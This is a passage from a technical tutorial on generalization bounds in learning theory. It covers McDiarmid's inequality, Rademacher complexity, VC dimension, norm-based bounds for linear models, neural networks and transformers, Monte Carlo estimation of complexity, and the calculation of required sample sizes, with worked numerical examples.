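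new gap of f ≤ old gap of f + b/n ≤ old D₊ + b/n

The right-hand side is the same for all f, so it also bounds the largest of the new gaps, and the new D₊ exceeds the old one by at most b/n. Swapping the two samples in the argument shows that D₊ also falls by at most b/n. The argument holds even though a different function may have the largest gap after the replacement.

With cᵢ = b/n for all n examples, Σᵢ cᵢ² = b²/n, and McDiarmid's inequality becomes

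P( D₊ ≥ E D₊ + s ) ≤ exp(−2ns²/b²)

This is exactly the bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one function fixed in advance. In the earlier calculation for a finite class, the number of functions M multiplied the failure probability. Here the size of the class affects only the mean E D₊, not the failure probability. Rinaldo and Hu (2019), in *Advanced Statistical Theory*, remark that the b/n argument works however complicated the supremum is, but depends heavily on the losses being bounded. With an unbounded loss, one extreme example could change D₊ by any amount.

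Most texts pass over a technical gap in this argument. A supremum over uncountably many functions need not be a random variable, and if it isn't, the probability that it exceeds t is undefined. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* assumes in a footnote that this does not happen. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, had to address the gap because they wrote out the whole proof, from symmetrisation to the final tail bound, for the proof checker Lean. They first prove the theorem for countable classes, then extend it to classes whose functions depend continuously on a parameter, provided that some countable set of parameter values comes arbitrarily close to every other value. The running example meets this condition. Its loss is continuous in w, so in any finite dimension the supremum over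 weight vectors with rational coordinates equals the supremum over all weight vectors.

### The probability of success

Write R, without an argument, for the Rademacher complexity Rad(ℓ∘F) of the losses at sample size n. Symmetrisation gives E D₊ ≤ 2R. Suppose the allowed deviation t is larger than 2R. A sample with D₊ ≥ t then exceeds the mean by at least t − 2R, and McDiarmid's inequality with s = t − 2R bounds the chance of drawing one. Hence

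P( D₊ < t ) ≥ 1 − exp( −2n(t − 2R)²/b² ), provided that t > 2R

The same bound often appears with the failure probability fixed and the deviation on the left: with probability at least 1 − δ,

D₊ ≤ 2R + b√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

It has uses outside prediction. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) applies it to control systems, where the sample consists of random disturbances and the learned function is used to bound the probability that the system's next state stays in a given set.

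The condition t > 2R is easy to forget because the formula still produces a number without it. In the running example at n = 100, R is 0.1 and t − 2R is −0.15. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the formula returns a success probability of 0.989. That number is meaningless because when t is below 2R, the mean of D₊ may lie above t, and a bound on deviations from the mean then gives no guarantee.

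In the running example, R = 1/√n, b = 1 and t = 0.05, so the exponent 2n(t − 2R)² simplifies to 2(0.05√n − 2)².

| n | R | t − 2R | Exponent | Success probability at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.0250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0.5 | 0.393 |
| 3,600 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 2 | 0.865 |
| 4,900 | 0.0143 | 0.0214 | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| 6,400 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 8 | 0.9997 |

There is no guarantee up to 1,600 examples, but with 6,400 the failure probability is at most about 1 in 3,000. The guarantee rises this steeply because more examples shrink R, which widens the gap between 2R and t, and also multiply the exponent directly. When n goes from 2,500 to 3,600, the larger factor n alone would raise the exponent from 0.5 to 0.72 and the guarantee from 0.393 to 0.513, with R held at 0.02. Reducing R to 0.0167 while keeping the factor n at 2,500 would instead raise them to 1.39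 and 0.751. Both changes together give 2 and 0.865. So just above the threshold, the guarantee improves mainly because R shrinks. At much larger sample sizes, 2R is negligible beside t, and the exponent grows roughly in proportion to n, as it does for a single function.

The last column gives a lower bound on the true probability of success for every distribution of examples. For a particular distribution the true probability can be far higher, so the entry for 2,500 examples does not mean that training will fail three times in five. Suppose every input is the same unit vector and every label is a fair coin toss. Under the clipped hinge loss, D₊ is then the distance between 1/2 and the fraction of positive labels in the sample. At n = 1,600 this fraction has a standard deviation of 0.0125, so a deviation of 0.05 is four standard deviations and the true probability of success is above 0.999,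 although the table's lower bound is 0. With only 400 examples, the probability is still about 95%.

The bound can be much too loose for every distribution at once. Rinaldo and Hu apply the method to threshold functions on the real line, which are 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The worst-case deviation is then the largest gap, over all points, between the share of the sample below a point and the true probability of falling below it. They calculate that this deviation exceeds 4√(ln(n+1)/n) + s with probability at most exp(−ns²/2), which gives no guarantee for a deviation of 0.05 until n passes 71,000. They add that the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which applies only to this class, is sharper. It bounds the probability of a deviation above t by 2 exp(−2nt²), so 1,060 examples are enough to keep the deviation within 0.05 with 99% confidence. Most of the difference comes from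 a crude estimate of the complexity, not from McDiarmid's inequality.

### Errors in both directions

Let D₋ be the supremum of R̂(f) − R(f), which measures how much worse than its true risk the sample can make a function look. One example moves it by at most b/n, and its mean is also at most 2R, so it obeys the same bound as D₊. The two-sided deviation D is the larger of D₊ and D₋. Adding the two failure probabilities gives

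P( D < t ) ≥ 1 − 2 exp( −2n(t − 2R)²/b² ), provided that t > 2R

or D ≤ 2R + b√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. In the running example the guarantee falls to 0.729 at 3,600 examples, 0.978 at 4,900 and 0.9993 at 6,400. At 2,500 it disappears, because twice exp(−0.5) is more than 1.

Sonoda and colleagues and Rinaldo and Hu instead apply McDiarmid's inequality to D itself and bound its mean by twice the complexity with absolute values, Radᵃᵇˢ(ℓ∘F). This avoids the factor of 2 in front of the exponential, but the larger complexity can mean that many more examples are needed. In the running example, subtracting 1 from the loss and using the contraction inequality for absolute values bounds the mean by 4/√n, so the guarantee would begin only above 6,400 examples. At that sample size, adding the two probabilities already guarantees a success probability of 0.9993.

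Their formula also looks different, with a failure probability of exp(−ns²/(2b²)), where s is the excess over twice the complexity. This is because their b bounds the absolute value of the functions, which allows an interval of length 2b. Replacing b with 2b in exp(−2ns²/b²) gives the same expression. For losses between 0 and 1, setting b = 1 in their formula gives a correct result, but the exponent is only a quarter of what the range allows.

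The running example's goal, an excess risk of at most 0.10, does not require the two-sided bound. As the first section showed, the excess risk is at most D₊ plus the amount by which the sample overstates the risk of the single best function g. At n = 4,900, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this amount reaches 0.05 by exp(−24.5), or about 2 in 100 billion. The probability of reaching the goal is therefore at least 0.989 to three decimals, as in the one-sided table, while the two-sided bound guarantees only 0.978.

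### A bound computed from the data

The complexity R is an average over samples from an unknown distribution, so in general we can only bound it from above. Once the learner has a sample S, it can use the empirical complexity Rad(ℓ∘F; S) instead, and McDiarmid's inequality shows that the two are close. For any fixed signs, replacing one example changes the signed average of each function's losses by at most b/n. The supremum of these averages therefore also changes by at most b/n, and so does its mean over the signs, which is the empirical complexity. The empirical complexity thus meets the same bounded-difference condition as D₊.

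*Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* derives the resulting bound by giving half of the failure probability to each of two events. With probability at least 1 − δ/2,

D₊ ≤ 2R + b√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

and, also with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

R ≤ Rad(ℓ∘F; S) + b√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Both hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The complexity enters the bound on D₊ with a factor of 2, so its error counts twice. One square root from D₊ and two from the complexity make three:

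D₊ ≤ 2 Rad(ℓ∘F; S) + 3b√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Splitting δ is unnecessary. Bartlett and Mendelson prove a bound of the same form for the maximum discrepancy between the two halves of a sample, and their deviation term, √(9 ln(1/δ)/(2n)), has the factor 3 but leaves δ undivided. We can do the same for the Rademacher complexity by applying McDiarmid's inequality once, to the difference D₊ − 2 Rad(ℓ∘F; S). Replacing one example changes this difference by at most b/n + 2b/n = 3b/n, and its mean is at most zero by symmetrisation. This gives the bound above with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ), which reduces the deviation term by about 7% at δ = 0.01.

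The saving also applies to errors in both directions. *Dimension Agnostic Testing of Survey Data Credibility through the Lens of Regression* (2025) divides δ into quarters and gets 3b√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)). Using the differences D₊ − 2 Rad(ℓ∘F; S) and D₋ − 2 Rad(ℓ∘F; S) leaves only two events to allow for, so the two-sided deviation D satisfies the textbook's one-sided bound with the same ln(2/δ) term.

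Computing the empirical complexity exactly would mean solving an optimisation problem for each of the 2ⁿ patterns of signs. Bartlett and Mendelson prove that one random pattern gives a good approximation, and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) lists this among the standard properties of Rademacher complexity. When losses lie between 0 and b, using a single pattern need not weaken the bound. We can subtract b/2 from every loss, so that each signed loss lies between −b/2 and b/2, and treat each example and its sign as one random item. Replacing an item then changes the supremum of the signed average by at most b/n, and subtracting the constant does not affect the mean of the supremum. The single-application argument therefore still works, with the same factor 3.

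Even for one pattern of signs, finding the supremum amounts to empirical risk minimisation with random labels, which is computationally hard for some classes. If the optimiser stops short of the supremum, the computed complexity is too small and the guarantee may be false. This is worse than stopping short in training, where a shortfall of known size only adds to the excess risk. A safe calculation needs an upper bound on the supremum or on the empirical complexity itself. For linear functions, the contraction inequality leads to a bound on the empirical complexity.

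The factor 3 can also make the data-dependent bound worse than the bound with the expected complexity. In the running example at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the textbook's deviation term is 0.049, compared with 0.015 in the bound with the expected complexity. The difference of 0.034 exceeds the complexity term 2R = 0.02, so the data-dependent bound would be worse even if the empirical complexity were zero. Since all these terms shrink as 1/√n, a larger sample does not change the comparison. At this confidence, the data-dependent bound is better only if the empirical complexity is lower than the best available bound on R by more than about 1.7/√n. That can easily happen when the bound on R must cover distributions much less favourable than the real one, for example when inputs could have length 100 but almost all have length 1.

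## Putting a number on the complexity term

The previous section's guarantees depend on the Rademacher complexity R, and the running example assumed R ≤ 1/√n without proof. An upper bound on R is enough, since overestimating R leaves a guarantee valid but weaker. The smallest upper bound available depends on what we know about the class, such as the number of functions in it, the number of label patterns it can produce or the length of its weight vectors. If we know little about the class but can search it well, we can also estimate R by simulation.

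### Finite classes

Suppose H contains M functions. On a fixed sample, each function h produces n values h(z₁), …, h(zₙ), which form a vector. If none of these vectors is longer than r, Massart's lemma gives

Rad(H; S) ≤ r√(2 ln M) / n

The proof in *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* resembles the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. Let Z be the largest of the M signed sums Σᵢ σᵢh(zᵢ), and let λ be any positive number. Jensen's inequality gives exp(λ E Z) ≤ E exp(λZ), and the exponential of the largest sum is at most the total of all M exponentials. For a single function, the signs are independent, so the mean of its exponential is a product of n factors. Each σᵢh(zᵢ) has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 2|h(zᵢ)|, so by Hoeffding's lemma its factor is at most exp(λ²h(zᵢ)²/2). Multiplying the factors and adding up the functions gives

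exp(λ E Z) ≤ M exp(λ²r²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E Z ≤ (ln M)/λ + λr²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln M)/r, where it equals r√(2 ln M), and dividing by n proves the lemma.

The vector of n losses between 0 and b can be as long as b√n. Subtracting b/2 from every loss halves this maximum length and, as before, leaves the complexity unchanged. So for M functions

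Rad(ℓ∘F) ≤ b√( ln M / (2n) )

For a finite class, adding up the failure probabilities of the individual functions gives a better guarantee than combining Massart's lemma with McDiarmid's inequality. In the first section, this gave a deviation of 0.05 for a thousand coin-tossing rules at 2,303 examples with 99% confidence. At the same sample size and confidence, Massart's lemma bounds the mean deviation by 0.077 after symmetrisation, and McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.032, for a total of 0.109. Applying the proof above directly to the gaps R(f) − R̂(f), without random signs, would halve the 0.077. Massart's lemma is more useful when F is infinite but produces only finitely many loss vectors on a sample. The direct argument about the gaps then fails, because two functions with the same losses on the sample can have different risks.

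### VC dimension

The threshold functions of the previous section have infinitely many cut-offs, but on n distinct points they produce only n + 1 patterns of outputs. The growth function Π(n) of a class of classifiers is the largest number of patterns the class can produce on n points.

A class shatters a set of points if it produces every possible pattern on them. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size d of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have d = 1. Intervals have d = 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Half-spaces in k dimensions have d = k + 1, which is also their number of parameters, but d can differ greatly from the number of parameters in other classes. The sine functions sin(ωt) have one parameter, ω, yet *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* notes that their signs can produce every pattern on arbitrarily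 large sets of points, so d is infinite.

When d is finite, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the growth function. Let G(n, d) be the largest number of patterns that a class of VC dimension at most d can produce on n points. If we ignore the last point, at most G(n − 1, d) distinct patterns remain. Some of them occurred with both labels on the last point, and these we have to count twice. There are at most G(n − 1, d − 1) of them, because if they shattered d points, the original class would shatter those d points together with the last one. Hence

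G(n, d) ≤ G(n − 1, d) + G(n − 1, d − 1)

Sums of binomial coefficients satisfy the same recursion with equality, so by induction Π(n) is at most the number of ways to choose d or fewer of n points. This number is at most (en/d)^d when n ≥ d. The number of patterns can double with each new point up to n = d, but after that it grows no faster than a power of n.

A vector of n outputs ±1 has length √n, so putting M = (en/d)^d into Massart's lemma gives

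Rad(F) ≤ √( 2d ln(en/d) / n )

Under the 0–1 loss, the mean of D₊ is at most Rad(F), so the right-hand side also bounds that mean. This bound depends only on the number of examples per unit of VC dimension. It is 0.335 with 100 examples per unit, 0.126 with 1,000 and 0.045 with 10,000. The formula holds for every distribution, does not depend on the size of the weights, and applies only to classifiers.

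It also does not quite have the form C/√n, because C would have to grow with the logarithm of n. Massart's lemma treats the patterns as if they were unrelated, although many of them differ on only a few examples. **Chaining** takes advantage of their closeness. It approximates every function by a member of a small, coarse set of representatives, then by a member of a finer set, and so on, and applies Massart's lemma to the corrections at each stage. The finer sets have more members, but the correction vectors are shorter. Write N(τ) for the number of representatives needed to have one within root-mean-square distance τ of every function on the sample. Delatte (2022), in *Maximal inequalities*, states the resulting bound, Dudley's entropy integral, for functions whose root-mean-square value is at most K:

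Rad(H; S) ≤ inf ( 4ε + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(τ)) dτ )

The integral runs from ε to K/2, and the infimum is over ε in that range. For a class of finite VC dimension, N(τ) has a bound that does not depend on n, so the logarithm of n disappears. For outputs 0 and 1, Delatte gives 19√(d/n).

The constant 19 makes the chaining bound useless for planning sample sizes. For the same outputs, Massart's lemma gives √(d ln(en/d)/(2n)), which is smaller until n/d exceeds about 10³¹³. Chaining is valuable for proving the right rate of decrease, and for classes such as neural networks, whose representatives are easier to count than their patterns.

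### Linear functions of bounded norm

For the running example we need a bound that does not grow with the number of dimensions. Let F contain the functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ A, and let every input satisfy ‖x‖ ≤ X. For fixed signs, the signed average of the outputs is the product of w with the vector (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ. The best w of length A points in the direction of that vector, so

Rad(F; S) = (A/n) E ‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖

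The mean of a length is at most the square root of the mean squared length. When we expand the square, each product σᵢσⱼ with i ≠ j has mean zero, and only the terms ‖xᵢ‖² remain. Therefore

Rad(F; S) ≤ (A/n) √( Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² ) ≤ AX/√n

In the running example, A = X = 1 and the clipped hinge loss has Lipschitz constant 1. By the contraction inequality, the complexity of the losses is at most 1/√n, the figure used so far, so the complexity constant is C = 1.

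The middle expression depends on the actual lengths of the inputs, so it is much smaller than AX/√n when nearly all of them are much shorter than X. It exceeds the exact complexity of F by a factor of at most √2. The contraction step that follows can loosen the bound by a larger factor.

A different norm is better when only a few of many input features matter. Suppose the absolute values of the weights add up to at most A, and each input coordinate lies between −X and X. A linear expression is then largest when all the weight is on one coordinate, so with k coordinates and two signs we need to consider only 2k functions. Massart's lemma bounds the complexity by AX√(2 ln(2k)/n). At n = 10,000 with a million coordinates and A = X = 1, the bound is 0.054.

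**Norms against VC dimension.** For 10,000 examples with 100 coordinates each and classifiers given by the sign of w·x, the VC dimension is d = 100 because there is no offset. The VC formula then bounds the complexity of the 0–1 losses by 0.167, while the norm bound for the clipped hinge loss is 0.01. These bounds are for different losses, and the hinge loss can average 0.7 on data that a linear classifier separates perfectly, as the first section showed. A fairer comparison uses a loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin grows from 0 to γ, and is zero when every margin is at least γ. This loss has Lipschitz constant 1/γ, so the norm bound becomes 0.01/γ. At γ = 0.3 this is 0.033, a fifth of the VC bound, and the two bounds are equal at γ of about 0.06. With only 10 coordinates, the VC bound falls to 0.063, and the norm bound is smaller only when γ is above 0.16.

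### Neural networks

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit computes a linear function w·x, sets it to zero if it is negative (the ReLU activation), and passes the result on with an output weight v. We can take the length of w outside the ReLU, which leaves a unit vector inside. The output is then a sum of ReLU functions with unit weights, whose coefficients have absolute values |v|‖w‖. The total of these over all hidden units is the path norm. If it is at most P, the signed average of the outputs is at most P times the largest absolute signed average of a single unit. By the contraction inequality for absolute values the mean of that maximum is at most 2X/√n, so

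Rad(F) ≤ 2PX/√n

The number of hidden units does not appear in this bound. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) relates the complexity to the path norm in this way and also gives a bound in terms of the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the path norm is never larger than the product of the Frobenius norms.

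For deeper networks, "peeling" removes one layer at a time and multiplies the bound by a norm of the removed layer. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, compare the results. With q layers, a bound from peeling has the order

X√q × (product of the Frobenius norms) / √n

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a similar factor, the square root of the depth plus the logarithm of the input dimension, multiplied by a product of norms. It contrasts this with bounds based on network size, which grow in proportion to width times depth.

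The bound's explicit dependence on depth is mild, but the product of Frobenius norms can grow exponentially with depth. Suppose each weight matrix has four singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. No layer can then lengthen a vector, yet each has Frobenius norm 2. For ten layers the product is 1,024, and at n = 10,000 the bound on the complexity is about 32 for inputs of length 1, although the network's outputs never exceed 1. Ledent and colleagues note that, in general, the required sample size grows as r^q for layers of rank r.

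Later bounds multiply spectral norms instead. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, so the product in this example is 1. Another factor measures how far each layer is from a reference matrix chosen in advance, such as its initial value. If all layers are equally far from their reference matrices, this factor grows as q^1.5. The dependence on depth therefore stays polynomial if the spectral norms are at most 1, but if they are all 2, the product is again 1,024. A later section uses a constant built from layer norms for a network of separately trained classifiers.

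Ledent and colleagues also take advantage of low rank. For networks of depth q whose layers have width m and rank r, their bound corresponds to a sample size of order mrq², apart from logarithms. Counting parameters gives m²q², which is 50 times larger at width 1,000 and rank 20. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) bounds the complexity of a different family of deep function classes. Its bound has an explicit dependence on depth of about √q if one constant of the class is at most 1, and about q otherwise.

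### Transformers

The transformer, the architecture of current language models, adds attention layers, in which each position of the input sequence collects information from other positions. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, determine the VC dimension almost exactly. With q layers, p parameters and inputs of T tokens, it is at most of order

q p ln(Tp)

and some architectures come close to this. The proof counts patterns. Once we fix which positions each attention head selects and which ReLU units are active, the output is a polynomial in the parameters, and a theorem of Warren limits the number of sign patterns that polynomials can produce. The result requires "hard" attention, which considers only the positions with the highest score. Real transformers use softmax attention, which spreads its weight over all positions. Yang and colleagues exclude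 it because it can simulate sigmoid units, whose VC dimension grows much faster.

For example, with 12 layers, 100 million parameters, 1,000 tokens and a hidden constant of 1, the VC dimension is about 30 billion. The VC formula then stays above 1 until there are more than five times that many examples. Doubling the input length T raises the VC dimension by less than 3%.

Computers store weights with finite precision, which makes the class finite. If each of p parameters can take v values, then ln M is at most p ln v. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, use this for a transformer that fits noise-free labels produced by another, possibly smaller transformer. The number of training sequences that suffices for an error below ε is

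n ≥ (1/ε) ( B ln v + ln(1/δ) )

where B is of the order of the parameter count. With 100 million parameters, 256 values and ε = 0.1, this is about 5.5 billion sequences if B equals the parameter count. Henry and colleagues also study a learner that draws random parameter settings until one fits the data. Its requirement grows with the product of the two transformers' widths instead of the square of the larger width, so a large model needs fewer examples to learn a simple target.

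Norm-based bounds avoid counting parameters, but several depend exponentially on depth. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) compares its results with those of Edelman and colleagues (2022) and of Trauger and Tewari (2024). The table lists the factor that multiplies 1/√n, omitting constants and logarithms, for hidden dimension m and bounded spectral norms. Here κ is the largest factor by which a layer can amplify a difference between two inputs.

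| Bound | No limit on rank | Rank at most r |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and Imaizumi | √q · m | √(rqm) |
| Edelman and colleagues | κ^q · q^1.5 · m | κ^q · q^1.5 · √(rm) |
| Trauger and Tewari | κ^q · q^1.5 · m^1.5 | κ^q · q^1.5 · √r · m |

A bound of this form falls below 1 only when n exceeds the square of the factor. For 12 layers and hidden dimension 768, that threshold is about 7 million examples with Sakai and Imaizumi's factor and no rank limit, and 590,000 at rank 64. With Edelman and colleagues' factor, κ = 2 and no rank limit, it is more than 10¹⁶. The omitted constants may be large, and Sakai and Imaizumi expect their own bounds to be too large to guarantee anything at practical scales. They therefore compare only how fast the factors grow, using small trained versions of the language model BERT. Their factor grew more slowly than Edelman and colleagues' with both depth and width.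 Their theory allows a different compromise between rank and Frobenius norm for each matrix, selected after training, but in this experiment the selection was pure rank for every matrix.

In *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) aim for an excess risk that shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. They use an "offset" Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a multiple of each function's mean square from its correlation with the signs. Their argument for matrices of limited rank supports the 1/n rate up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem for limited norms appears to take a logarithm twice. In the lemma behind it, the logarithm of the number of representatives is proportional to 1/τ², where τ is the distance to the nearest representative, but the theorem uses the logarithm of that quantity. Without the extra logarithm, the best choice of τ gives a rate of n^(−1/3),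 which is slower than 1/√n.

### Monte Carlo estimation

The bounds so far depend on a few summary numbers, and they can be far too high for a particular sample. Simulation uses the sample itself. To avoid a maximisation for every possible sign pattern, we can follow *MCRapper* (2020) and draw a few patterns at random:

1. Draw n random signs.
2. Find the function whose losses, after subtracting b/2, have the largest signed average, and record that average.
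3. Repeat with fresh signs until there are K recorded values, and take their mean.

McDiarmid's inequality supplies the error term. Changing one sign in one draw changes that draw's maximum by at most b/n, and so changes the mean of the K values by at most b/(nK). There are nK signs in total. With probability at least 1 − δ over the signs,

Rad(ℓ∘F; S) ≤ (mean of the K values) + b√( ln(1/δ) / (2nK) )

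At n = 10,000, b = 1 and δ = 0.01, the error term is 0.015 for one draw and 0.0015 for a hundred draws. *Sharper convergence bounds of Monte Carlo Rademacher Averages through Self-Bounding functions* (2020) uses the theory of self-bounding functions, whose fluctuations are small when their mean is small, to try to get smaller error terms.

Threshold functions allow a comparison with the other methods. Suppose we sort 10,000 distinct inputs from lowest to highest and add up the random signs in that order. The best threshold is where the running total is highest, so one pass through the sorted data finds the maximum. The average maximum is also known from the theory of random walks, which gives the exact complexity.

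| Method at n = 10,000 | Complexity of the threshold functions |
|---|---|
| Massart's lemma with the exact count of 10,001 patterns | 0.0215 |
| VC formula with d = 1, for outputs 0 and 1 | 0.0226 |
| Chaining, 19√(d/n) | 0.19 |
| Monte Carlo with 100 draws, including the error term | about 0.0094 |
| Exact value | 0.0079 |

The Monte Carlo figure is less than half the VC figure. *Efficient Centrality Maximization with Rademacher Averages* (2023) reports the same advantage over Massart's lemma and VC dimension, even with few Monte Carlo draws, when searching for the most central sets of nodes in a network.

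The advantage can disappear in the final guarantee. With the VC figure, the 99% bound on D₊ is 0.045 + 0.015 = 0.060. A bound computed from the data needs three times the allowance for an unlucky sample (see the previous section), so it is about 0.016 + 0.046 = 0.061. More draws do not reduce the 0.046, which comes from the randomness of the examples. For thresholds, however, every sample of distinct inputs has the same empirical complexity, and repeated inputs can only lower it. The Monte Carlo figure therefore also bounds the expected complexity, and we can use the smaller allowance of 0.015. The bound on D₊ is then 0.019 + 0.015 = 0.034, with 98% confidence after adding the failure probabilities for the signs and the sample.

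All of this assumes that step 2 finds the true maximum. The error term covers only the random choice of signs, not an optimiser that misses the maximum. If the optimiser falls short by 0.1 on average, the bound on D₊ is too low by about 0.2. Repeating the draws does not reduce this error, because every draw errs in the same direction.

The memorising classifiers of the first section show how badly this can fail. Their complexity under the 0–1 loss is 1/2, and D₊ is 1/2 on every sample. The optimiser's random targets are a loss of 1 where the sign is positive and 0 where it is negative. Suppose it reaches only 60% of them. With equal numbers of positive and negative signs, it records 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. At n = 10,000 this gives a 99% bound on D₊ of about 0.25, which is false for every sample because D₊ is always 1/2. We cannot detect the mistake from the recorded value alone, since a perfect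 optimiser on a simple class could also record 0.1.

For some classes we can find the exact maximum or a proven upper limit on it. For linear functions the exact maximum is the largest weight norm times the length of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ, so in the running example we can simulate the complexity of F exactly and then apply contraction. When the maximisation is a convex problem, its dual gives an upper limit even if the optimiser stops early. *MCRapper* covers partially ordered families, such as the patterns studied in data mining. There, a search can discard a branch once an upper limit shows that nothing in it beats the best value found so far. For a deep network, gradient descent on random labels gives only a lower limit on the maximum, so a guarantee has to use the norm or parameter-count bounds instead.

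## Solving the bound for the sample size

Once we have an upper bound on the complexity, we can solve the guarantee for n. If the complexity is at most C/√n, one line of algebra is enough. If the bound contains ln n, we need a short iteration. If the only good bound comes from the data, we have to collect the data in stages.

### The closed form

With probability at least 1 − δ, the one-sided deviation D₊ is at most 2R + b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). When R ≤ C/√n, both terms are constants divided by √n, so D₊ is at most t if

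(2C + b√(ln(1/δ)/2)) / √n ≤ t

Solving for n gives

n ≥ ( (2C + b√(ln(1/δ)/2)) / t )²

In the running example, C = 1 and b = 1. For t = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 2 + 1.517 = 3.517. Dividing by 0.05 gives 70.35, and squaring that gives 4,948.9, so 4,949 examples are enough. Lowering the failure probability δ to one in a million raises the numerator to 4.628 and the sample size to 8,569.

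The 4,949 examples are the sum of three parts, which come from expanding the square. The complexity term alone requires 1,600, the size up to which the table of success probabilities gave no guarantee. The confidence term alone requires 921, as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single function. The cross term adds the remaining 2,428, so adding only the two separate requirements would give about half of the total.

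| Allowed deviation t | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 945 | 1,238 | 1,489 | 2,143 |
| 0.05 | 3,778 | 4,949 | 5,956 | 8,569 |
| 0.025 | 15,110 | 19,796 | 23,821 | 34,274 |

Reducing the failure probability δ takes far fewer extra samples than reducing the allowed deviation t. Cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the sample size by 73%, while halving t quadruples the sample size. This is because the failure probability falls exponentially as n grows, but the deviation shrinks only as 1/√n. Doubling the sample of 4,949 gives either a failure probability of about 1 in 48 million at the same t, or an allowed deviation of 0.035 instead of 0.05 at the same δ. It therefore makes sense to choose a very small δ without much thought and to spend the effort on justifying t.

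The sample size also depends heavily on the constant C. Using a contraction factor of 2 when 1 is enough doubles C and raises the sample size from 4,949 to 12,177.

For rough work there is a simpler formula. Since (x + y)² is never more than 2x² + 2y², it is enough to have

n ≥ (8C² + b² ln(1/δ)) / t²

This gives 5,042 in the running example, only 2% more than the exact solution, because the two terms in the numerator happen to be of similar size.

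### From excess risk to sample size

The running example's goal is an excess risk of at most 0.10 with 99% confidence. Under the cruder of the two decompositions in the first section, this requires the two-sided deviation to stay within 0.05. Because deviations in both directions count, ln(2/δ) replaces ln(1/δ), and the closed form gives 5,264 examples.

The sharper decomposition bounds the excess risk by D₊ plus the amount by which the sample overstates the risk of the best function g. Giving each part a failure probability of δ/2 leads to the condition

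2C/√n + 2b√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) ≤ ε

and therefore to

n ≥ ( (2C + 2b√(ln(2/δ)/2)) / ε )²

With ε = 0.10 this is 2,762 examples, a little more than half as many. At that size, D₊ takes up 0.069 of the 0.10 allowance and g takes up 0.031. The reduction in sample size ranges from none for a single function to approaching a factor of four for a very rich class, where C dominates.

We can reduce the sample size a little more by applying McDiarmid's inequality only once, to the sum D₊ + R̂(g) − R(g), so that we don't have to split δ. Replacing one example changes this sum by at most 2b/n, and its mean is at most 2R, so the requirement falls to 2,535 examples. If the optimiser may stop up to 0.02 above the minimum, only 0.08 of the allowance is left, and the sharper decomposition with split δ requires 4,316 examples.

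The same slack appears outside learning. *Efficient Centrality Maximization with Rademacher Averages* points out that an earlier algorithm for finding central nodes in a network stopped only when the deviation was at most half the tolerated error. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the paper replaces it with one that can be met earlier.

### When the complexity contains ln n

For classifiers of VC dimension d, the complexity bound was √(2d ln(en/d)/n). We cannot isolate n when it also appears inside a logarithm, but we can put the terms in the same form as before and leave the logarithm on the right:

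n = ( (2√(2d ln(en/d)) + b√(ln(1/δ)/2)) / t )²

This version uses the classifiers' complexity for the losses as well, which is simple and safe but wasteful. To solve it, guess a value of n, compute the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. For d = 10, t = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, two different starting points give these values:

| Step | Starting low | Starting high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
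| 1 | 284,502 | 439,743 |
| 2 | 397,538 | 412,170 |
| 3 | 408,781 | 409,995 |
| 4 | 409,718 | 409,818 |

Both columns approach 409,802. Convergence is fast because the right-hand side depends on n only through the logarithm. Near the solution, each step reduces the error about twelvefold. Starting high is safer because the values then decrease towards the solution, so each is a sufficient sample size even if we stop early. Starting low gives values that are all slightly too small.

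Under the 0–1 loss, the Rademacher complexity of the losses is half that of the classifiers, so we can drop the factor 2 in front of the first square root. The same iteration then gives a sample size of 99,947, about a quarter of the simple answer.

There are also closed forms that avoid the iteration. Slides for a Brown University course on probabilistic methods quote one for a two-sided deviation of at most t:

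n ≥ (32d/t²) ln(64d/t²) + (16/t²) ln(1/δ)

For the same inputs this gives about 1.62 million examples, four times the result of the simple iteration. Covering both directions explains little of the difference, since it would raise the iterated answer by less than 1%. Closed forms like this show how the sample size grows with d and t, but a few steps of iteration on a calculator give a much tighter number.

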